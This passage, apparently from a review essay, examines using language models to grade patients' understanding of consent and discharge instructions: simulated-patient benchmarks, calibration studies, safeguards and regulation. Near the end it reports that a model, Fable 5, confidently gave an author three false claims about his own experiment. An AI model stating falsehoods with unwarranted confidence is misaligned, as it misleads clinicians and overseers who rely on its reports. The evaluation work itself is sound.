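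Savage and colleagues conclude that the quiz accurately identified users who could not give informed consent. But they report no independent check on the 57 who passed, so the number of false passes is unknown. The families who spoke to staff took no quiz, so the two groups' understanding can't be compared. The chat took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 76 for speaking to staff, but families chose their own method.

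### Consent tools that answer questions

Newer consent tools use language models, but mostly to answer people's questions. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built an assistant that looks up answers in a study's consent documents. They tested its accuracy on 36 questions with known answers and its behaviour on 100 questions designed to mislead it or draw it into inappropriate advice. Five research staff also rated its answers, with averages above 4 out of 5 for most topics. No prospective participants tested it, and it does not assess whether anyone has understood.

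Their method of counting refusals would still suit a grader. RESPECT refused 97 percent of the questions it should have refused and answered 69 percent of the legitimate ones. GPT-4, given the consent form directly, refused 90 percent and answered every legitimate question. Part of the difference comes from a filter that rejects questions outside the assistant's scope. Without the filter, RESPECT refused 94 percent and answered 86 percent, so the filter stopped three more improper questions out of 100 and about six more legitimate ones out of 36. A grader that can return "no verdict" faces the same trade-off. Researchers could report how many ungradable answers it declines to grade and how many gradable ones it declines by mistake.

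*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies found in a February 2025 search. Models answered common patient questions in 18 of the studies and wrote consent documents in ten. Only five studies used AI in the consent conversation itself.

In one of these five, a trial on coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries), patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks better than patients who had the usual consent conversation with a physician. In another trial, men talked to ChatGPT before an appointment about a vasectomy. Clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for men who had only the appointment, and the consultations were about three minutes shorter. The ratings were clinicians' impressions, not a test of what the men knew. For the consent conversations, Dababneh and colleagues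 report comprehension, clinicians' impressions, anxiety and satisfaction, but no check of a model's grading of patients' answers.

### Simulated patients

If a language model plays the patient, researchers can run thousands of conversations without risk to anyone. Overlapping teams have used this method in DischargeSim, DischargeBench and the NoteAid chatbot, which learned from a simulated patient's test scores.

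| Project | Cases | Model playing the patient | Test after the conversation | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DischargeSim, Yao and colleagues | 49 real notes | GPT-4o-mini | Multiple choice | A nurse and a physician compared conversations |
| DischargeBench, Jang and colleagues | 320 real cases | Llama 3.3 70B | Six open questions, graded by Gemma 4 31B | Three physicians labelled 119 answers |
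| NoteAid, Jang and colleagues | 10,000 synthetic notes for development, 100 real notes for testing | GPT-4o-mini | Multiple choice | 13 students took the test |

In DischargeSim, Yao and colleagues had 18 models play the doctor. The simulated patient answered 85 percent of the questions correctly after talking to the best model, GPT-5-mini, and still answered 53 percent correctly after talking to the worst, a very small Qwen model.

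The format of the questions explains some of that. Each question offered a right answer, a plausible wrong one and an irrelevant one. A patient who had learned nothing could rule out the irrelevant option, guess between the other two and score 50 percent, so the conversations with the small Qwen model may have taught the patient almost nothing. A patient could score 85 percent by knowing about 70 percent of the answers and guessing the rest in the same way.

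In DischargeSim, a nurse and a physician compared two conversations for each case and chose the better one. Their choices agreed with each other (kappa 0.715), and a model's ratings agreed with theirs somewhat less (kappa 0.591). This is reasonable evidence that the model can recognise a good explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model can grade patients' answers, because DischargeSim used an answer key to grade the exam.

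DischargeBench comes closer to a real comprehension check because the simulated patient answers in its own words. To measure only what the simulated patient had learned from the conversation, Jang and colleagues removed the diagnosis, treatments and medical history from its prompt before asking the questions. They also told it to answer only from the conversation and to say "I don't know" if a topic had not come up. However, prompting cannot remove the model's general medical knowledge.

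The best of the eight models tested, GPT-5.5, left its patients with an average score of 0.72, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a partially correct one as 0.5. That average could mean that 72 percent of the answers were correct and 28 percent incorrect, or that 44 percent were correct and 56 percent partially correct, and patients in the first case would be in much more danger.

Every model got its lowest scores with distrustful patients. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 with neutral patients and 0.53 with distrustful ones. Jang and colleagues report that these low scores occurred mostly because the simulated patient could not restate its diagnosis, and they suggest that persuasive strategies such as teach-back matter.

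Another possible explanation for some of the drop is that distrustful patients would not answer, even though they had learned the material. The prompt describes them as people who refuse to answer questions that seem intrusive or unnecessary, and they kept this personality during the test, where a missing answer counts as "incorrect". Real patients may also refuse to answer, and a grader that marks a refusal "incorrect" would record a misunderstanding when the patient was only annoyed.

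### How simulated patients differ from real people

Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of DischargeBench's simulated patients and rated how well each matched its assigned personality, education and other traits. On every trait, at least 91 percent of the ratings were favourable. The physicians evidently found the simulations convincing, but a simulated anxious patient may still give different answers from an anxious person.

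The simulation also failed most often with the patients who were hardest to teach. About 17 percent of sessions with distrustful patients broke down or hit the length limit, compared with 2 percent of sessions with neutral ones. In 116 of the 1,525 completed sessions with GPT-5.5, the simulated patient revealed that it was an AI, and Jang and colleagues included those sessions when calculating the scores.

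DischargeBench leaves out many of the patients who most need a comprehension check. It includes only adults aged 18 to 65, excludes anyone with a recorded psychiatric or cognitive diagnosis, and assumes fluent English.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, compared simulated answers with people's. They recruited 99 adults online, who imagined being the patient, read three of four discharge summaries and answered ten multiple-choice questions about each. Two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models answered the same questions while playing people of different ages, ethnicities and levels of education.

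The models matched people better on questions about a summary's content than on questions about its clarity. Even on content, they were not very close. When people were grouped by education, the gap between a model's most common answer and the group's was 1.5 to 2.5 times the gap between the answers of two random halves of the group.

The models also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. When people rated the clarity and difficulty of one long, complicated summary, 23 percent of their answers fell in the middle of the scale or one step below it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose only the two most favourable options.

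All four models were closer to participants with college degrees than to those without, judging by the most common answers on content. But the average difference was small, and when Ma and colleagues compared the full spread of answers, two of the models were slightly closer to the less educated group. The evidence for this result is therefore weaker than the evidence for the missing uncertainty.

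The study is a limited test of comprehension because the participants were not patients, and some of the content questions asked whether they knew their diagnosis, not what it was. A person and a model could both choose "Yes" even if they would have named different diagnoses. But if simulated patients rarely sound unsure, test answers written by them will include few replies like "the white one, I think, maybe at night?" A grader is most likely to get those answers wrong, so it may be more accurate on simulated patients than on real ones.

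In a small experiment from the NoteAid project, thirteen students played patients and chatted for 15 minutes with an educator about a discharge note that only the educator could see. They then took a multiple-choice test.

| Educator | Students | Average health literacy score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 5 | 33.2 | 65.0% |
| NoteAid chatbot | 4 | 34.25 | 71.9% |
| Expert | 4 | 35.75 | 75.0% |

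Jang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot taught better than non-experts, but they ran no significance test because the groups were so small. The scores are consistent with an eight-question test on which the three groups gave 26 right answers out of 40, 23 out of 32 and 24 out of 32. If so, the chatbot's and the expert's groups were one answer apart. The groups with higher test scores also had higher health literacy scores, so the educator may not explain the whole difference. The result is encouraging for such a small model, but the study was only a pilot, and it tested the chatbot's teaching rather than any grading.

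### Errors that two models share

Using a model to grade simulated patients can also hide omissions in the explanation they were given. Suppose a discharge note lists fever among the reasons to return to hospital, but mentions calf pain, a possible sign of a blood clot, only in an earlier paragraph. The model that explains the plan might cover the fever and miss the calf pain, and the simulated patient then repeats that explanation. If the grader also missed the earlier paragraph when it extracted the reference answer, it marks the incomplete answer "correct".

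How often this happens depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose the explaining model and the grader each misread 10 percent of instructions. If their errors are independent, both misread the same instruction 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and most errors show up as disagreements. If they always misread the same instructions in the same way, both are wrong 10 percent of the time and no errors are noticed. The true figure is probably in between, and neither DischargeBench nor NoteAid measures it.

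The risk is greatest when one model is used for several tasks. In the NoteAid project, GPT-4o-mini wrote the test questions for the synthetic notes, simulated the patient who answered them, and scored the chatbot's conversation strategies. If it misread a note when writing a question, it could easily misread the chatbot's explanation in the same way, and training would then reward the chatbot for explanations that agreed with the mistake. Jang and colleagues partly guarded against this by also testing the chatbot on real notes with questions written by experts.

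DischargeBench uses models from different developers for the patient and the grader. This should reduce shared errors, although in the earlier experiments with panels of graders, models from different developers still shared many. The physicians' labels are a better safeguard. Jang and colleagues asked the physicians to judge each answer against the discharge note, whereas the grader used a reference answer it had extracted itself, so the physicians could catch a fact that the reference had left out.

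The weighted kappa of 0.622 given earlier comes from this comparison, which covers 119 answers from 25 cases. Jang and colleagues do not say how many of the disagreements were false passes. The comparison also cannot correct for differences between simulated and real patients, because physicians can show that a grader misjudged an answer but not that a real patient would have written a different one.

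### A trial in which ChatGPT scored patients

In a trial published in 2026, a language model scored what real patients had understood. Sun, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients at a hospital in Lanzhou, China, to three groups (*Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*). One group got the usual talk from staff and a printed manual. The other two listened to a recording made with voice-cloning software, one group in their doctor's voice and the other in their own.

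Afterwards, all the patients recited what they had learned, and ChatGPT calculated the percentage of key points they got right. The researchers also gave them a knowledge questionnaire and, a month after discharge, a scale that measured how well they were following their treatment.

| Average score | Usual education | Doctor's voice | Patient's own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key points recited, straight after | 73.2 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
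| Key points recited, before discharge | 68.5 | 82.3 | 88.6 |
| Knowledge, one month after discharge | 65.2 | 78.6 | 83.5 |
| Treatment adherence, one month after discharge | 21.6 | 24.7 | 26.6 |

These improvements are large, but the grading can't have caused them, because ChatGPT scored all three groups. The recordings are a likelier cause. Staff adapted the recorded material to each patient's education, job and concerns, while the usual-education group got the standard version, so the comparison with usual education can't separate the effect of the cloned voice from that of the personal content. The two recorded groups differed only in the voice, which makes the gap between them better evidence that hearing one's own voice helps.

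The scoring could have exaggerated the benefit. Patients who had listened to a script may have recited it in words closer to the standard text, and a grader that favours familiar wording would give them more credit. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the questionnaire showed similar differences, although ChatGPT may have helped to score that too.

Another reason for caution is that the patients knew which kind of education they were getting. The paper also reports diagnoses inconsistently. Its table titles describe the patients as having lung cancer, but the baseline data list more than a third of them under cardiovascular disease.

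Before the trial, Sun and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with those of three senior nurses, using recordings from 30 volunteers. In the first version, software transcribed each recording and ChatGPT looked for verbatim matches with the standard text, giving a weighted kappa of 0.72. In the second, ChatGPT received the audio itself and compared the meaning, and the kappa rose to 0.87. The researchers chose the second version to reduce transcription errors, which is consistent with the evidence on speech recognition. But the second version also accepted paraphrases, which may have helped just as much.

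The high kappa of 0.87 measures agreement on volunteers' recitations of one or two minutes each, while the trial patients were older and in hospital. It does not show that ChatGPT could safely grade single answers. The percentage score also gives every key point the same weight, so with 20 key points, a patient who got only the dose wrong would still score 95%.

The 2025 trial in the consent review used ChatGPT to help inform patients before a knee replacement. These patients were less anxious and more satisfied than those who had the usual consent process. Together, the two trials suggest that AI can improve patient education, but neither tested whether grading patients' answers adds any benefit.

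### The missing study

None of these studies compares a model's grades with clinicians' labels for real patients' free-text answers. Sun and colleagues used real speech but only had an overall score. The clinicians' labels in Jang and colleagues' study were for a simulated patient's answers.

A study that filled this gap would ask patients about their own instructions on the day they go home. It would include people over 65, people with little schooling and people answering in a second language. Two clinicians would label the answers independently, and the researchers would publish all nine counts and show the results for high-risk medicines separately.

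The study would not have to be very large. About 170 patients answering six questions each would give 1,000 answers. If a fifth of those were wrong, a false-pass rate of 5 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 points, before allowing for the grouping of answers by patient. Estimating the rate separately for insulin or blood thinners would require many more patients.

A nurse should also talk to each patient afterwards, without having seen the answers or the verdicts. Otherwise the study would count a patient who typed the right words without understanding them as a success.

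A randomised trial would be needed to show that grading helps patients. One group would answer questions and get graded feedback. A second would answer the same questions and see the right answer whatever they typed, a comparison that PaniniQA's evaluation lacked. A third would get the usual education with no questions. A week later, researchers would test what the patients knew and watch them measure a dose. If the first two groups did equally well, any benefit would come from the questions and explanations, and the only remaining reason for grading would be to tell staff which patients need help.

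## Which verdicts to accept and which to send to a person

A hospital that uses a grader can accept the verdicts that are most likely to be right and send the rest to a nurse, an approach called selective grading. This requires a confidence score for each verdict and a threshold for accepting it. With a threshold of 90 percent, the system would accept a verdict given with 95 percent confidence and send one given with 70 percent to the nurse.

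### Calibration error

Selective grading depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a grader's confidence matches how often it is right. If a grader is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the verdicts it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

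> calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here n is the total number of verdicts, nₖ is the number in group k, aₖ is the share of that group's verdicts that are right, and cₖ is the group's average confidence.

Suppose a grader gives 800 verdicts with 95 percent confidence and gets 90 percent of them right, and gives another 200 with 75 percent confidence and gets 65 percent right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

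Selective grading requires both a low calibration error and higher confidence in right verdicts than in wrong ones. The grader in this example is right 85 percent of the time overall. If it gave every verdict with 85 percent confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but a nurse could not tell which verdicts to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out this weakness of calibration error in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

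### A test of seven models

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on three collections of students' answers: SciEntsBank, Beetle (short answers about electronics) and RiceChem (long answers about chemistry). The models decided whether each answer met one item in a marking guide, which is much like checking for one required element in a patient's answer.

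The researchers measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, ran it five times and counted how many verdicts agreed, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to its "yes" or "no". The last three columns of the table show the average share of answers that the four larger models could grade if no more than 10 percent of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

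| Source of confidence | Calibration error, all models | SciEntsBank | Beetle | RiceChem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own rating | 0.166 | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.229 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Probability of "yes" or "no" | 0.235 | 20% | 1% | 0% |

Repeated runs did badly because all five verdicts were the same 89.5 percent of the time, although the models were right only about 74 percent of the time. A threshold can't separate verdicts with the same score, so the system has to accept all of the unanimous verdicts or none. Accepting them all would exceed the 10 percent limit.

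The models' own confidence ratings were more useful but still weak. GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model, gave a right verdict higher confidence than a wrong one about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues lowered the error limit to 5 percent, their best runs could grade only 11 to 20 percent of the answers.

### What this means for a clinic

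Suppose a ward discharges 20 patients a day and asks each six questions. At the best average in the table, the system would accept 37 of the 120 verdicts, and about four of those 37 could be wrong. Nurses would have to read the other 83 answers.

Almost every patient would still need a nurse. If the system has a 31 percent chance of accepting each of a patient's six verdicts, independently of the others, it accepts all six for fewer than one patient in a thousand (0.31⁶). Even if it accepted 90 percent of verdicts, nearly half of the patients would have at least one answer referred. Selective grading can therefore save nurses some reading and show them what to ask about, but it will not replace many of their conversations with patients.

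A clinic can do better by having people label some of its own patients' answers first. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, used this approach with a smaller OpenAI model and about 460 labelled answers from SciEntsBank. After they used the labels to correct the confidence scores, repeated runs had a lower calibration error (0.029) than the model's own ratings (0.051), the reverse of the March result. The two findings are compatible because labels can show how often a unanimous vote is correct.

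Cong and colleagues then computed one score from the model's confidence, the length of the answer, and whether people had given similar answers different labels. When they set aside the least certain 40 percent of answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 70 to about 90 percent. The 60 percent they kept is roughly twice the share that the larger models could grade in the March study with the same error limit. To use this score, though, the clinic would need labelled answers to its own questions.

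A confidence threshold that works on one set of answers may fail on another. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to grade exams and referred its uncertain grades to a simulated teacher. On engineering questions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the share graded automatically from 90 to 45 percent and raised the weighted kappa of the accepted grades from 0.67 to 0.84. But on one batch from SciEntsBank, the accepted grades had a kappa of 0.41, not much better than the 0.33 of the referred grades. The model's confidence also had to be adjusted upward for a data mining course and downward for the other two datasets.

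*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a more formal way to use human-labelled cases to choose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds only while new answers resemble the labelled ones, so a clinic that sets its threshold using answers about wound care should not reuse it for answers about insulin.

A clinic's limit should also apply mainly to false passes, whereas the 10 percent in the March study covers both false passes and false rejections.

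### Why current models need their own test

The seven models in the March study were all open-weight and were right on roughly three-quarters of the items. A clinic would probably use a stronger commercial model and could then perhaps accept far more verdicts. To find out, it would need calibration figures, which developers rarely publish. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reported calibration.

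In independent tests, strong models differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer questions about financial documents and state their confidence. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 answers with at least 90 percent confidence, and 83 percent were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 95 percent of the time when its confidence was 90 or higher and 65 percent of the time when it was in the 80s. Accepting only answers with confidence of 90 or higher would therefore have screened out some of Fable 5's errors but none of GPT-5.6-sol's. Sánchez's scoring program sometimes marked right answers wrong, so the overconfidence may be smaller than it looks.

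Vague answers deserve a separate test because the grader should be less confident about them. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence hardly changed as clinical questions became more ambiguous, while GPT-5 was slightly too cautious throughout. A clinic could submit answers such as "same as before" and "the white one, I think" and see whether the grader's confidence drops.

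Half-right answers are another difficulty. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, and warns that confidence is much harder to calibrate where partial correctness is common. A confidence score for one required element should therefore be easier to interpret than one for the verdict "partially correct".

### Safeguards and their costs

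Confidence is a weak safeguard by itself, but a clinic can combine it with others.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-choice question | The program can't misread the answer | Patients can guess or recognize the right option |
| Check of each required element | A missing frequency or warning sign is easier to notice | Someone has to write and maintain the list |
| Exact matching of doses and dates | Catches changed numbers and units | Rejects right answers written another way |
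| Second question | Can reveal a misunderstanding that the first missed | Takes the patient's time and adds false rejections |
| Second model | Disagreement reveals some errors | Costs more, and the models share mistakes |
| Clinician for critical items | Can ask follow-up questions and watch the patient measure a dose | Takes staff time |

Fixed-choice questions suit facts with a few plausible answers, and one option can be a common misunderstanding. The scripted genomic consent chat worked this way. A patient who guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and will get two unrelated questions both right one time in 16.

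Exact matching is better for blocking doubtful passes than for rejecting answers. Sánchez's program marked right answers wrong because they had a date in another format or "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Allowing for such differences changed 46 verdicts, but Sánchez warns that every added equivalent could also let a wrong answer pass.

The grader in the 1,000-answer example passes 20 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of right ones. If patients must pass two questions about the same fact and the grader's errors are independent, it will pass only 4 percent of patients who misunderstand the fact, but also only 81 percent of those who understand it. The grader may repeat its mistake if both questions have the same wording, so the second should ask for something different.

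A second model is the least convincing of these safeguards. Sánchez tested models from six companies. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47 percent were missed by most of the six under the original scoring, and 14 percent after a provisional correction. The size of the overlap is uncertain, but the models tended to fail on the same questions under both scorings. A clinic can still send an answer to a nurse when two models disagree.

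The second model can also grade only the doubtful cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a system in which a cheap grader keeps its confident verdicts and passes the rest to a stronger model. This saves money, but the cheap grader's confident mistakes never reach the stronger model. When the models judged prose without a reference, they were still confident even though their accuracy was close to chance.

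Most clinics would probably do best to check each element, match doses and dates exactly, and ask a second question when an answer is unclear. A clinician should check the critical elements regardless of the grader's confidence.

### Ranking uses by what a wrong verdict costs

How many safeguards a clinic needs depends on the harm that a false pass could do. Suppose p is the probability that a pass is right, H is the harm of a false pass and R is the cost of having a nurse review the answer, both in the same units. Accepting the pass without review makes sense only if the expected harm is smaller than the cost:

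> (1 − p) × H < R, or p > 1 − R / H

If a false pass is 100 times as bad as having a person review the answer, the clinic should accept a pass only if it is more than 99 percent likely to be right. The multiples in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Use | Possible result of a false pass | Harm compared with a review | Passes that must be right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
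| Practice quiz before a conversation with staff | A misunderstanding lasts until the conversation | 5 times | 80% | The grader |
| Discharge teach-back on routine care | Poor wound care or a missed appointment | 100 times | 99% | The grader if it passes a test at this level, otherwise a nurse |
| High-risk medicines, such as insulin or blood thinners | An overdose or serious bleeding | 10,000 times | 99.99% | A nurse, pharmacist or doctor |
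| Research consent | Someone joins a study without understanding its risks | No sensible multiple | Not applicable | A qualified member of the research team |

The practice quiz is at the top only because staff will talk to the patient afterwards. If staff on a busy ward start to skip that conversation, the quiz is serving as the discharge check and needs the stricter standard.

For high-risk medicines, the grader must be accurate and the hospital must be able to show that it is. To show that 99.99 percent of passes are right, a hospital would have to check about 30,000 of them without finding an error. It is simpler to have a person check every answer about these medicines, and the grader can still help by highlighting what seems to be missing.

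The order of the last two uses is debatable, because an insulin error can kill within hours, while most people who misunderstand a study can withdraw later. I put consent last because a person who has not understood a study has not really agreed to it, even if the study does them no medical harm. False rejections matter here too, since they could keep out people who understand the study but write in a second language.

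### US and EU rules

For clinical trials of medicines, Article 29 of the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation (2014) requires a suitably qualified member of the investigating team to give participants the trial information in an interview before they consent. In that interview, "it shall be verified that the subject has understood the information". The interviewer must also sign the consent document.

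On this wording, a grader could help an investigator prepare for the interview, but a passed quiz could not replace the interview. Article 30 lets a member state waive the interview and the verification for some trials that assign treatments to whole groups instead of individuals. Among other conditions, the trials must be low-risk, take place in a single country and use authorised medicines as approved.

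In the United States, *Use of Electronic Informed Consent* (2016) is nonbinding joint guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), researchers may use optional questions to assess understanding but cannot delegate the legal responsibility for obtaining consent to the electronic system.

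US rules on the software itself are less specific about this use. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support programs fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. This version is dated January 6 and replaces the one from 2022, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. The FDA says its existing digital health policies still apply to software that meets the definition of a device, including software for patients or caregivers. CITI Program, which trains researchers, describes decision support for these users as "generally device territory".

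These statements don't settle whether a program that grades patients' answers is a device. A developer should ask the FDA before using such a program in care.

*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues, 2026) names the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act among frameworks that emphasise transparency, reproducibility and testing on new cases. The paper does not discuss comprehension checks.

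### When staff rely on a recorded pass

How far staff rely on a recorded "understood" may depend on how certain it sounds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which people were likely to act on a model's wrong answer if it sounded confident, and to double-check a right one if it sounded hesitant. That research did not involve nurses reading records, but a one-word verdict shows no sign of doubt. It also overstates what was checked, because the patient may have answered only one question about one tablet.

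The record should instead show the question, the patient's own words and the relevant instruction. For example, it could read, "Asked when to take Xarelto. Wrote 'one in the morning'. Instruction: once daily with food." A nurse can see at once that the patient did not mention food. The record should also give the time of the answer.

The grader's explanation is not a substitute for the patient's words. While Sánchez was preparing his paper with Fable 5, the model gave him accurate tables and, in the same confident tone, three false claims about the design of his own experiment. He noticed the errors because he knew the design and checked the documents, but a nurse with 83 answers to read may not notice similar errors in a grader's explanations.

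Hospitals can measure whether nurses rely too much on the grader by occasionally adding made-up patients to a training queue, marking their wrong answers as passed, and counting how many the nurses catch. If the nurses miss most of them, the hospital can hide the grader's verdict until the nurse has judged the answer.

### A test before use

Before a grader makes decisions alone, the hospital should test it on at least 300 wrong answers that two qualified people have labelled. If the grader's false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers it passes, is p, the chance that it passes none of n wrong answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 percent and 300 answers, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if the grader passes none of the 300, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. For any n wrong answers with no false passes, the 95 percent upper limit on the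 rate is about 3 divided by n.

| False passes among 300 wrong answers | Observed rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

We learn much less from small tests. When Sánchez checked 25 of his program's passes and found no errors, he noted that the true error rate could still be as high as about 13 percent.

The 1 percent limit is a share of wrong answers, not of all answers. If a fifth of patients' answers are wrong, a grader that meets this limit would make at most about two false passes per 1,000 answers. A hospital that collects 50,000 answers a year could still have 100 false passes. That may be acceptable for questions about appointment dates, but it is another reason to have a person check answers about insulin doses.

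The 300 wrong answers should come from many patients and cover many questions, because 300 versions of the same mistake would mostly test one weakness. If a fifth of real answers are wrong, staff would need to label about 1,500 to find 300 wrong ones. They can fill gaps by altering correct answers, such as by changing a unit or removing a "not", but should report those results separately. The hospital needs another 300 wrong answers for each group of high-risk medicines, even if the grader will only highlight problems for staff.

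The test should also include right answers, because a grader that rejected everything would make no false passes. If the grader rejected 30 of 300 right answers, its false rejection rate would be 10 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The hospital should test the whole system as patients will use it, including the threshold, the matching program and any speech recognition.

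If the grader fails, the developers will probably rewrite the prompt to fix the mistakes they have seen. They then need 300 new wrong answers, for the same reason that a revised marking guide needs a new set of answers.

A pass on this test applies only to the model version tested. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 difficult or unanswerable multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, did worst, behind models from the previous generation. Five of the 15 did worse than a program that guesses at random and states 25 percent confidence.

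The hospital should ask its provider for a fixed model version and repeat the test before changing the model, prompt or threshold. It can start by running the old and new versions on the same answers and having a nurse read every answer whose verdict changed. That quickly shows whether the new version is more lenient, but the hospital still needs fresh answers to set a new threshold.

Staff should keep checking a random sample of the passes that the system accepts, including the most confident ones, because nobody would otherwise see the wrong passes. The checks need to continue even if the model stays the same, because patients and instructions change. If the system accepts 100 passes a day and a nurse checks five of them, the hospital will have checked 300 in two months.
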